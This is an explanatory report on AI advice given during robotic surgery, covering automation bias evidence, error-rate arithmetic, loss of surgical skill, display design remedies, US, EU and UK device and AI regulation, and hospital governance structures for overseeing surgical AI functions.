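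Wang and colleagues asked 40 clinicians to assess 200 possible knee ligament injuries with and without AI. Accuracy rose from 87.2% without AI to 96.4% with it, but automation bias, meaning clinicians following wrong advice, accounted for 45.5% of the remaining errors (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*). Errors fell from about 13 per 100 assessments to fewer than 4, and fewer than 2 of those came from following the AI, so the advice prevented many more errors than it caused.

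Large trials outside surgery also found benefits when software pointed to something a doctor could check. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which AI-supported screening found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 54.8% of patients when they used software that flags possible growths and in 40.4% when they did not.

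Results were weaker for open-ended reasoning. Fifty doctors solving written cases scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors evidently left much of its good advice unused. Sánchez suggests that a flagged spot is easy to check, whereas checking a diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. No trial has tested that explanation, but it fits the heart surgery cases, where the errors were hidden in long, mostly sound analyses.

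Better decisions don't always produce better results for patients. Leivaditis and colleagues describe a study of 1,197 lung operations in which AI-made three-dimensional models helped surgeons plan. In the matched comparison, surgeons carried out the planned operation in 97.3% of cases with the models and 80.0% with ordinary scans, but patients' outcomes were largely similar.

### What the rates would mean over 1,000 advice events

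Suppose an advisory function gives advice 1,000 times and is wrong 5% of the time. If surgeons accepted and rejected its advice at the same rates as in the gallbladder experiment, the results would be as follows:

| | Surgeon follows it | Surgeon rejects it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 731 | 219 | 950 |
| Wrong advice | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 761 | 239 | 1,000 |

The surgeons would reject 20 of the 50 wrong pieces of advice and follow the other 30. Their review would lower the share of wrong advice only slightly, from 5% of the advice they received to about 4% of the advice they followed. Because the sample is small, the number of wrong pieces they followed could plausibly be between about 25 and 36.

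They would also reject 219 correct pieces of advice. Only about one in twelve of their rejections would be of wrong advice, so a hospital couldn't count software errors by counting overrides. Some of these rejections would do no harm, because a surgeon may choose another cut that is just as safe, but rejecting a correct warning about a bile duct is much more dangerous.

Improving the software may be easier than getting surgeons to catch more of its errors. If the software's error rate fell from 5% to 2.5% and surgeons still caught 39% of errors, as they did in the experiment, they would follow about 15 wrong pieces of advice instead of 30. With the error rate still at 5%, they would have to catch about 70% of errors to get the same result.

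### Why real operations may differ

Surgeons may catch more errors while operating than they did in the experiment, because they can do more than look at a still frame. They can move the camera, pull on the tissue, wait for smoke to clear or ask a colleague, and they have a patient to protect. A surgeon who follows wrong advice may also avoid injuring the patient by realising after the first small cut that something is wrong.

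Other conditions would make errors harder to catch. Surgeons may trust a function that is right 95% of the time more than mock overlays that are wrong nearly a third of the time, and after a hundred good suggestions they may barely look at the next one. Real errors may also cluster where inflammation or bleeding hides the anatomy, leaving the surgeon less to check the advice against. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) cites evidence that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

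In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists under time pressure didn't follow wrong advice more often, but they made more severe errors when they followed it.

Nobody knows which of these effects is strongest in an operating theatre. A hospital could treat the figure of 30 pieces of wrong advice followed as a starting assumption and replace it with its own data, but it shouldn't use the figure to predict injuries.

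### Whether surgeons lose skill

AI advice can also affect how doctors work without it. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

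The study was not randomised, so changes in the patients or the season could explain some or all of the fall. It also doesn't show that any loss of skill is permanent. Sánchez searched four databases in the summer of 2026 and found no other direct study of skill loss after doctors had used AI. Whether surgeons lose skill in the same way is unknown, but a hospital needs to consider it, because a surgeon may have to operate without the advice if the system breaks down or is suspended.

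Trainees may never acquire the skill. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, a trainee who gets continuous step-by-step prompts may complete an operation without forming a lasting understanding of the anatomy, the order of steps or what to do when something goes wrong. The paper proposes checking whether trainees still perform well once the guidance is removed. A teaching hospital could have them operate on a simulator, or identify structures on video, with the overlay switched off.

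### Remedies in the design of advice

Software can withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. Researchers have tested this with clinicians, though not during surgery. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found less harm from automation bias overall but more false negatives, where clinicians miss something that is there. Wang and colleagues estimated that withholding the outputs most likely to mislead would reduce automation bias by 41.7% in their knee study, but they didn't test this with clinicians.

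In surgery, the extra false negatives could be serious. If an overlay disappears when the software is unsure, the surgeon may think there is no duct or artery nearby. The screen should therefore distinguish "nothing found" from "unable to tell".

Another remedy is to have the surgeon commit to a judgement before seeing the advice. The surgeon might mark the intended cut and only then turn on the overlay. Any disagreement would be obvious, and the hospital would have a record of the surgeon's unaided judgement. This doesn't eliminate automation bias, since the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* worked in this order and still abandoned some correct judgements. It is unclear whether it reduces the bias, because testing that would require a comparison with people who saw the advice first. Committing first also suits a planned step, such as the first incision, better than an urgent warning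 about bleeding.

Showing a model's uncertainty is widely recommended but has less evidence behind it. *FASL-Seg* (2025), which describes software that outlines anatomy and tools in surgical video, proposes future clinical tests that would mark areas where the model is unsure and let surgeons hide the overlay with a foot switch. Displaying uncertainty only helps if the numbers are accurate, and a probability with two decimal places can look more exact than the data behind it. Explanations are not a reliable substitute, because *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

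The foot switch may be important. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. They were labelling data rather than operating, but a surgeon with both hands on the controls has even more reason to avoid a menu.

One relevant trial has examined how doctors respond to wrong advice after training. Forty-four doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases. Half of them received advice with serious errors planted in three of the cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the others despite the course. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

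The course also taught AI in general, so the trial didn't test the training that Hashimoto and colleagues recommend, which covers the known failures of the system a surgeon will use. A hospital could test that training cheaply by mixing wrong overlays into recorded operations and comparing how many errors surgeons catch before and after it. The hospital could also use this exercise in credentialing, when it decides who may use the function.

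## What regulators, device law and accreditors require

Device law mostly applies to the company that sells an advisory function and requires far less of the hospital that uses it. The most detailed duties for hospitals are in the European Union's AI Act, but as of December 2026 they don't yet apply to surgical robots. In the United States, the leading hospital accreditor has published guidance on AI, but hospitals don't have to follow it.

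### How an advisory function reaches the American market

Most surgical robots are in class II, the FDA's middle tier of risk, and reach the market through 510(k) review. The manufacturer compares the new device with an older one of its choosing, called the predicate, and must show that both have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

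This comparison works well for a new grasper, which an engineer can test against its predecessor, but less well for advice. Advice should be judged by whether surgeons make better decisions with it, and a manufacturer can often show equivalence without measuring that. TruDi's third version, for example, passed without clinical data.

The public entry for a surgical robot contains little information about the advice the robot gives. According to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026), the agency received Intuitive's application for the da Vinci model IS5000 on 6 June 2025 and found the robot substantially equivalent on 16 January 2026. The whole robot is classified under the regulation for endoscopes, and the entry doesn't list its software functions, so a buyer has to open the attached summary to look for them.

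If no predicate exists and the risk is low or moderate, the manufacturer can ask for De Novo classification, as Smith+Nephew did for TESSA, its knee surgery overlay. The FDA then sets conditions, called special controls, for the whole new category. A competitor with a similar overlay can name TESSA as its predicate and use the cheaper 510(k) route. It must meet the same conditions, which don't include a clinical trial. Devices in the highest class need premarket approval, which usually requires trials in patients.

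### When decision-support software is not a device

Some software that advises clinicians needs no FDA review. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act took certain decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device. The agency set out its reading of that exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance issued in January. To stay outside the definition, software must meet all four of these conditions:

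- It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that records signals.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision or offers recommendations about it.
- It lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

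Whether software that gives advice during surgery counts as a device usually depends on the image condition, which CITI Program, a training provider, calls a "bright line". Software that colours a bile duct is a device because it analyses the endoscope's picture. Software that reads a patient's record and recommends an antibiotic before the first incision might not be a device, in which case no regulator checks it before the hospital uses it.

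The condition on independent review depends on what the manufacturer intends. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), it covers software "intended for the purpose of enabling" a clinician to review the basis for its recommendations. A manufacturer doesn't have to prove that clinicians review that basis, or that they catch errors when they try. The heart surgeons in the earlier experiment could read every step of the answers and still approved some that later looked wrong.

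Critics complained that the FDA's 2022 guidance added conditions the statute doesn't contain. One of them now chairs the Senate's health committee, according to Covington. The January guidance replaced the 2022 version, but the FDA cannot remove the image condition by revising its guidance. As Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, that condition comes from the statute.

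General-purpose chatbots fall outside these arrangements in practice. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that regulators have not evaluated or authorised them as clinical decision support, and that users can get round developers' limits on medical use. If a surgeon in theatre consults one on a phone between steps, the surgeon is taking advice from a tool that no hospital purchasing committee has reviewed.

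### Changes after clearance

A manufacturer must file a new 510(k) if a change to a cleared device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer makes that judgement first and documents smaller changes in its own files. A hospital can therefore receive an update that the FDA has not reviewed.

A predetermined change control plan goes further by letting the FDA clear some changes in advance. Hashimoto and colleagues explain that the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will retrain and update the model. The FDA reviews this plan with the original application, and the manufacturer can then make any change the plan covers without another submission. For example, a plan might let a company retrain its bile duct overlay on new videos if accuracy on a fixed set of test cases stays above an agreed level.

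Such a plan benefits patients because a company can correct a known weakness in weeks rather than wait for another review. But the fixed test cases may not closely resemble a hospital's own patients, so accuracy could fall in its operating theatres even as it improves on the test.

Hospitals can look up whether a device has a plan. The FDA entry for the da Vinci IS5000 shows that the agency didn't authorise one, so Intuitive can't use this route for the version cleared in January. The company can still make the smaller changes that need no new submission. Federal device law doesn't require hospitals to test an update before surgeons use it.

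The FDA's wider plan for AI software, which Hashimoto and colleagues trace to a 2019 proposal, also includes public reports on how devices perform in real use. Hospitals could compare their own results with these reports. No general rule yet requires manufacturers to publish the accuracy of an advisory function after sale.

### What an American hospital must report

Under the FDA's medical device reporting rules, an American hospital must report a patient's death to both the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days of becoming aware that a device may have caused or contributed to it. It must report a serious injury to the manufacturer within the same period, or to the FDA if it doesn't know who the manufacturer is. The manufacturer then normally has 30 calendar days to report to the FDA, or 5 working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm.

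The rules define "serious injury" and "contribute" broadly enough to cover bad advice. Serious injuries include those that need surgery to prevent permanent damage, and a device can contribute to one through poor design, inadequate labelling or user error as well as a malfunction. If a surgeon follows a robot's wrong label and cuts a bile duct, the hospital can't decline to report the case just because the surgeon made the final decision.

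The 10 days start when medical staff employed by or affiliated with the hospital learn of the event, even if the risk office doesn't hear of it until later. The hospital must also have written reporting procedures, keep its files on each event for at least two years, and send the FDA a yearly summary of its reports. Staff can use MedWatch, the FDA's voluntary reporting scheme, to report wrong advice that hurt nobody.

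### Why the reports and recalls cannot give rates

The FDA publishes these reports in its adverse-event database. As with TruDi, the counts can't be converted to a rate, because the database doesn't show how many operations took place or what share of events people report.

The number of reports about an overlay is not enough to work out how often it harms patients. Forty reports could come from 20,000 operations in which the overlay harmed 1 patient in 100 and a fifth of the injuries were reported. They could also come from 100,000 operations in which it harmed 1 patient in 1,000 and two fifths of the injuries were reported. The overlay is ten times as dangerous in the first case. A hospital that knows how many of its operations used the overlay can work out its own rate, but only if its staff recognise and record the injuries.

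Recalls are easier to count, because the manufacturer and the FDA have already agreed that something needs correcting. Reuters cited research from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale that linked 60 FDA-authorised AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the rate for devices authorised under similar rules. Early recalls suggest that some problems appear only in ordinary use, which is a reason to watch a new function most closely in its first months. But a recall may only require a software patch or a new warning, as with TruDi's curettes. The figures also cover AI devices of all kinds, few of which surgeons use while operating.

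### Two European laws for one function

In the European Union, two laws cover an advisory function that uses AI. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires the manufacturer to obtain a CE mark before sale. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a notified body, an independent testing organisation, must check the evidence. The AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including rules on training data, accuracy and human oversight.

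The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), published in June 2025, gives official answers on how the AI Act and the MDR fit together. According to OpenRegulatory's explainer, also titled *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), most AI devices that need a notified body are high-risk under the AI Act, but the Act doesn't change their class under the MDR. *Artificial intelligence*, a statement by Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, confirms that one procedure will cover both sets of requirements, so manufacturers don't need two separate approvals.

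An overlay sold as separate software is itself a device, so it is high-risk if a notified body must assess it. For an overlay built into a robot, the test may instead be whether it is a safety component of the robot. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed that term in July 2026. AI used only for "non-safety related aspects of user assistance" no longer counts as a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger health still does.

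A manufacturer could describe a built-in overlay as user assistance, but the second half of that rule should cover any label that surgeons rely on when they cut. A display of the current step of the operation is harder to classify. A force gauge that simply displays a sensor reading may not be AI, in which case only the MDR applies. A hospital can ask the manufacturer for its classification in writing, since the hospital's own duties depend on the answer.

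### What the AI Act will require of hospitals

The AI Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority a deployer. For a surgical robot, that is normally the hospital. European Commission's *Article 26* contains its main duties for high-risk systems:

- It must use the system according to the manufacturer's instructions.
- It must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
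- It must monitor the system on the basis of the instructions and, where relevant, pass information to the manufacturer.
- If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must tell the manufacturer or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use.
- After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the manufacturer, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.
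- It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them.
- It must tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

The duty to suspend is unusual because it applies before anyone is hurt. If theatre staff repeatedly see an overlay highlight the wrong duct, the hospital may already have reason to suspect a risk, even though surgeons have ignored the overlay each time. American reporting rules would not apply to those events.

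The other duties are easier to meet without effective oversight. Hospitals must monitor the system according to the manufacturer's instructions, so Article 26 doesn't clearly require them to compare advice with pathology or expert video review unless the instructions do. Logs stored on the manufacturer's servers may be outside the hospital's control. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. Both TruDi lawsuits described earlier were still open more than two and a half years after the operations, and by then a hospital that kept logs for only the minimum period would have deleted them.

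A hospital could probably meet the wording of Article 26 by naming a surgeon as the human overseer, but the overlay experiment suggests that surgeons working alone miss many errors. The requirement for "authority" matters more if the hospital gives that authority to someone who can switch the function off for everyone.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act doesn't require hospitals to tell patients when a surgical robot's AI helps to make decisions about them. The article's duty to inform people covers only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and education, whereas a surgical robot is high-risk because it is a medical device. National rules on consent may still require the surgeon to mention the software.

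A hospital may also take on a manufacturer's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, for instance by retraining an overlay on its own videos. Under the amended Article 25, the original manufacturer must then give the hospital technical documents, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A hospital that only uses the product has no equivalent right under that article.

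### When the European duties start

The rules for high-risk AI in medical devices were due to apply from 2 August 2027. The Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, delayed them by a year, to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Duty on hospitals and manufacturers to promote AI literacy, reworded in July 2026 |
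| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to limit manufacturers' duties that overlap with device law |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in medical devices, including hospitals' duties under Article 26 |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The literacy duty is the only one of these that hospitals must meet today. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes it as shifting towards support from governments, but the European Union regulation still requires deployers to take measures to develop their staff's understanding of AI. They don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A general course would probably comply, though such a course didn't fully protect doctors from wrong advice in the earlier trial.

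Some robots may stay outside the Act well after 2028. If a manufacturer sells the first unit of a model before 2 August 2028, later units of that model are exempt as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A private clinic could buy such a robot in 2031 and have no duties under Article 26. Public hospitals may have to comply by August 2030 if national law treats them as public authorities. Whether a hospital has legal duties could depend on whether the manufacturer considers an update a significant design change. A hospital can avoid that uncertainty by writing the duties into its purchase contract.

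The Commission's power to trim overlapping duties covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. It doesn't cover Article 26, so the Commission can't use it to remove the hospital's duties. A separate revision of the MDR could still change them. In December 2025 the Commission proposed taking medical devices largely out of the AI Act, but lawmakers rejected this in the Omnibus, according to Gleiss Lutz, a law firm. MedTech Europe, which represents manufacturers, now calls the MDR revision "the critical vehicle" for its remaining concerns. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Testing organisations have objected to the member states' version,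 and TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* warns that fewer independent checks would leave gaps in safety.

Until 2028, the MDR and national law govern reports of injuries. The MDR gives manufacturers 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in a patient's health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. It requires member states to encourage hospitals to report incidents, but each state decides whether to make reporting compulsory. Germany, for example, requires professional users to report suspected serious incidents without delay.

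### The United Kingdom's clinical safety officer

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates an advisory function as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had to report serious incidents within similar deadlines to those in the EU. Hospital staff can report to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme, but device law doesn't require them to.

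Unlike American and EU law, England's rules require hospitals to name a person who must examine the safety of the health software they use. NHS England publishes two mandatory standards under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. DCB0129 covers the manufacturer, and DCB0160 covers the organisation that puts the software into use. Both the manufacturer and the organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in managing clinical risk.

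Under DCB0160, the hospital lists the ways the software could harm patients, estimates how likely and serious each is, and decides how to reduce the risk. It records the results in a hazard log and a safety case, a reasoned argument that the software is safe enough to use there. For a gallbladder overlay, the log might contain "colours the wrong duct" and "disappears without warning when smoke fills the picture". The clinical safety officer reviews the safety case before the software goes live, and the hospital updates it after significant changes or incidents.

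This comes closer to governing advice than anything American hospitals must do, because it starts from how the software could mislead staff in a particular setting. But it relies on people to foresee the hazards, and it doesn't specify how often a hospital should measure accuracy or what error rate should lead it to switch a function off. The standards were also developed around systems such as electronic records and prescribing software. If an overlay is built into a robot, the team that buys surgical equipment may not think to involve the clinical safety officer.

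The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on new rules. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* describes it as a "non-statutory advisory body". HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reported that a call for evidence drew 761 responses, and that 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety. People who answer such calls tend to have strong views, so the figure is weak evidence of what clinicians in general think.

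The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. The government's press release, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), presents them as a way to give patients faster access to AI with proportionate safeguards. The recommendations don't change anyone's duties until the government or the MHRA acts on them, so in December 2026 English hospitals still work under the existing device rules and the two NHS standards.

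### What accreditors ask for

The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of American hospitals, inspects them against its own standards. Medicare, the federal insurance programme, accepts the commission's ordinary accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets many of the programme's conditions for payment. Those conditions require hospitals to maintain equipment and track adverse events, but include no specific rules for software that advises surgeons.

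In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies, published guidance on AI. It recommends written AI policies, local validation and continued monitoring, according to AHA's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* (2025). Local validation means testing a tool on the hospital's own patients, which FDA clearance doesn't require. The guidance also covers privacy, data security, bias and the reporting of safety events. It is non-binding, according to *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues.

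In 2026 CHAI followed it with detailed governance playbooks, and the Joint Commission launched a certification in the responsible use of AI. To earn it, hospitals must show that they have the governance, safeguards and monitoring processes, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The certification is voluntary and open to hospitals that the Joint Commission doesn't accredit, according to MedWrench's *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification*.

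The certificate covers the organisation. The programme doesn't evaluate individual AI products or decide which uses are appropriate, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman. A certified hospital could therefore have a sound AI policy but use an overlay whose accuracy nobody has measured in its own theatres. A hospital starting from nothing may find the playbooks more useful than the certificate, since they cover oversight committees, risk assessment and the supervision of suppliers.

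### Duties by party and jurisdiction

The table shows duties as of December 2026. Entries marked "2028" are AI Act duties that will apply from 2 August 2028, with the exemptions for older models. The column for England includes device rules that apply across Great Britain.

| Party and duty | United States | European Union | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer: obtain clearance before sale | Yes, if the software is a device | Yes, under the MDR; AI requirements added in 2028 | Yes, if the software is a device |
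| Manufacturer: report serious harm | Usually within 30 days | Within 2, 10 or 15 days | Within 2, 10 or 15 days |
| Manufacturer: publish accuracy in real use | No general duty | No general duty | No general duty |
| Hospital: assess the risks of a function before use | Voluntary guidance | No general duty under the MDR or AI Act | Yes, under DCB0160 |
| Hospital: name someone responsible for the software's safety | Voluntary guidance | 2028, as human oversight | Yes, a clinical safety officer |
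| Hospital: report death or serious injury | Yes, within 10 working days | Depends on national law; 2028 under the AI Act | Voluntary to the MHRA |
| Hospital: report wrong advice that harmed nobody | Voluntary | 2028, if it suggests a risk | Voluntary to the MHRA |
| Hospital: keep logs of advice | No specific federal duty | 2028, for at least six months | No specific duty |
| Hospital: suspend a function that may be unsafe | No specific federal duty | 2028 | No fixed trigger |
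| Hospital: check advice against pathology or video review | Voluntary guidance on monitoring | No explicit duty | No explicit duty |
| Surgeon: record whether they followed the advice | No specific federal duty | No specific duty | No specific duty |

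## Which body oversees the robot and who holds which duty

England requires a hospital to name a clinician who is responsible for the safety of its software. American hospitals have no such rule, and European ones won't have one until August 2028, so most hospitals must decide for themselves who oversees a robot's advice. They need an oversight committee with authority to approve, restrict and suspend advisory functions, and a named person for each job that can't wait for the committee to meet.

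### What hospitals do now

Recent surveys cover hospital AI in general rather than surgical robots. The largest comes from ONC, the US government's health technology office, which published its 2024 data in September 2025. Among hospitals using predictive AI in their electronic records, 82% had checked at least some of their models for accuracy. After introducing the models, 79% monitored at least some of them, but only 58% monitored all or most. The survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's IT, yet 18% didn't know whether their hospital monitored any models. If that person doesn't know, the hospital probably isn't acting on any monitoring results.

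A 2025 survey of 233 American health systems found that 88% used AI but only 17% had a mature governance structure and a fully formed strategy (Becker's Hospital Review, *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance*). In the same survey, 70% of finance chiefs reported some kind of governance process, up from 41% a year earlier (Fierce Healthcare, *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*). UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026) covers just over two dozen health system leaders, of whom 92% said they evaluate other companies' AI tools before use. Their methods ranged from formal test protocols to limited pilots, and only 44% had a dedicated testing environment.

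Oversight seems to weaken after launch. Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reports that committees for new tools now exist almost everywhere, but it is much less clear who checks a tool 18 months later. Yet 16 of the 19 governance frameworks reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* call for maintenance and monitoring.

### Members, powers and reporting line

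George proposes a robotics steering committee with clinical, technical, financial, legal and executive members. In their white paper for SAGES, Hashimoto and colleagues propose a governance committee that includes AI and informatics experts, clinicians and patients. George doesn't mention patients, and the SAGES proposal doesn't mention lawyers or finance staff. A committee that oversees advice during surgery could draw on both:

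- **Surgery:** one surgeon who uses the function and one who doesn't, because regular users may have stopped noticing its faults.
- **Anaesthesia:** an anaesthetist, who follows the whole operation from beside the patient while the surgeon sits at the console.
- **Nursing:** a theatre nurse, who sees how the team really uses the screen and takes on new technical tasks when a robot arrives.
- **Device engineering:** an engineer who knows which software version each robot runs.
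- **IT:** someone responsible for the network, the logs and protection against cyberattacks.
- **Legal and risk:** someone who can read the vendor's contract and knows what the hospital must report.
- **Patients:** two members rather than one, so that neither has to disagree with a room of professionals alone.

Finance staff should help decide whether to buy a robot. But a finance director who has promised the board a return on the purchase has a reason to keep the robot's features in use, and so probably shouldn't vote on whether to suspend a feature.

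George wants the committee to decide which autonomy levels are acceptable for which operations, who approves updates that change the robot's behaviour, how staff validate its recommendations before clinical use, and what data the vendor may receive. To govern advice, the committee also needs the power to limit a function to certain surgeons or operations and to switch it off. If a committee meets regularly but refers major decisions upward, George takes that as a sign of a half-developed programme. A hospital can check its committee's authority by asking whether the head of surgery could turn on an overlay that the committee had rejected.

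The committee reviews decisions made in the surgical department, so it would be better for it to report to the board member or board committee responsible for patient safety. The Duke University health policy institute's white paper *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) recommends that hospitals refer significant AI-related events to the AI governance body and, when warranted, to senior leaders. It recommends doing this within existing quality and audit work rather than through a parallel system.

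### Keeping the vendor out of the decision

George argues that when nobody at a hospital is in charge of its robots, the vendor's representatives take on that role and steer the programme towards the company's priorities. Vendors also lead most training in robotic surgery, Singh (2026) reports in *Are Hospitals Ready for AI-Powered Surgical Robots?* Singh cites a report that found only three independent governance guidelines for robotic surgery programmes worldwide, all from the United Kingdom.

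A few procedural rules would help. The vendor's representative may present evidence and answer questions but must leave before members discuss and vote. Members must declare any payments from manufacturers and may not vote on the products of a company that pays them. The surgeon who performed both disputed TruDi operations, for example, was a paid consultant to Acclarent. A surgeon in that position may know more about the product than anyone else in the hospital, so the committee might want to hear from them even though they couldn't vote.

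The committee still needs information that only the vendor has. Joyce and colleagues recommend requiring vendors to flag version changes that may affect patient safety and agreeing on a process for reporting concerns. Hospitals often leave these terms out of their contracts. Six in ten hospital AI contracts don't require anyone to revalidate a model after a significant update, according to Newswire's *AI Governance Helps Hospitals Turn Stalled Pilots Into Fast-Track ROI*. That figure comes from a market research firm's press release, so it is only a rough guide.

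There is little evidence that any committee makes surgery safer. George cites Henry Ford Health System, where a single committee of surgical, financial and technical staff reportedly led to better use of the robots and less dependence on vendors. Neither result shows that surgeons received better advice or caught more errors in it.

### A robotics committee, an AI committee or a joint panel

A robotics committee, which George favours, knows the operations, the machine and the theatre team, so it can judge whether a wrong label would matter at a given step. However, it may never see advice from systems other than robots, such as TESSA's knee overlay or separate video software. Its members may also be the people who campaigned to buy the robot. Joyce and colleagues recommend that the teams that introduce and oversee a tool share as few people as possible. A robotics committee that both runs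 the programme and judges its software would go against that recommendation.

A hospital-wide AI committee is more independent and can see risks across departments, which Hashimoto and colleagues say hospitals miss when each department buys AI by itself. In ONC's survey, 66% of hospitals using predictive AI had a committee or task force dedicated to evaluating it. Joyce and colleagues describe the process at Bryan Health, where a central group decides whether a proposed tool needs full review. If it does, five subgroups (clinical, IT and security, legal and compliance, quality, and data analytics) each apply their own 12-question assessment, and the central group combines the results into one risk profile.

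An AI committee may never review a robot's advice features. Digital Health Insights describes the same problem in business software, where new AI products go to the committee but AI that a supplier switches on inside an existing system doesn't. An overlay added in a robot update could escape review in the same way, and a force gauge might escape because nobody thinks of it as AI. Few members of a hospital-wide committee may have seen a robotic operation, either.

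The hospital could instead form a joint panel, with three or four members from each committee, to decide on any system that advises a surgical team, whether or not it uses AI or is part of a robot. This adds another meeting, and each parent committee may assume that the other is paying attention. The panel therefore needs written authority to decide without seeking approval from both committees.

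A joint panel looks like the best choice for a hospital that already has both committees, because neither committee's usual responsibilities fully cover advice given during surgery. A hospital with only one committee would do better to expand that committee's responsibilities and add the missing members. These recommendations rest on a judgement about where mistakes are likely, since George lists comparisons of governance models among the research still to be done.

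Any of the three bodies needs to know which tools it oversees. Joyce and colleagues recommend a searchable inventory of every clinical AI tool, with its purpose, its intended users and the person accountable for it. For surgical robots, each advisory function needs its own entry, because one machine may have a force gauge, a ruler and an anatomy overlay that fail in different ways.

### The people who do the daily work

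A committee that meets monthly can't monitor a function every day. Hashimoto and colleagues would give much of that work to a chief health AI officer, a senior leader who vets new models, manages those in use, monitors their performance and phases out poor ones. UC San Diego Health has made such an officer accountable for all its AI, though the role is still uncommon, according to Healthcare IT News' *Accountability for all artificial intelligence used by a health system*. Hospital leaders disagreed in 2024 about whether they needed the post. Ellen Wiegand, chief information officer at VCU Health in Virginia, argued that the work takes dedicated time and can't be an "other duty as assigned".

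If one senior officer oversees the robot, everybody knows whom to ask. But an officer who both vets a tool and monitors it is checking their own decision, so the hospital's quality department should review the monitoring. The officer may also be responsible for dozens of tools outside surgery and is unlikely to notice that an overlay has started colouring the wrong duct.

George proposes a role closer to the theatre, an automation safety officer who watches the robot's behaviour for anomalies, manages software updates and acts as the hospital's expert on how the robot fails. The role resembles that of England's clinical safety officer, but no law requires it, and George doesn't say that the holder must be a clinician. An English hospital could add these duties to its existing officer's job if the officer has time for them.

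The safety officer could also check before an operation that the overlay is suitable for the patient and the procedure. Hashimoto and colleagues compare this to the work of a hospital pharmacist, who checks that a drug a doctor has prescribed suits the patient. If the manufacturer tested the overlay only on patients without severe inflammation, for example, the officer could tell the surgeon not to rely on it for a badly inflamed gallbladder.

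Device engineers would take on more as well. Traditionally they make sure that equipment meets its specification, but George argues that they should also be able to:

- interpret a manufacturer's validation report, including its error rates and confidence intervals;
- judge whether an update has changed performance enough to need clinical review;
- trace where recordings of operations go and who can see them;
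- maintain a dashboard of the function's accuracy.

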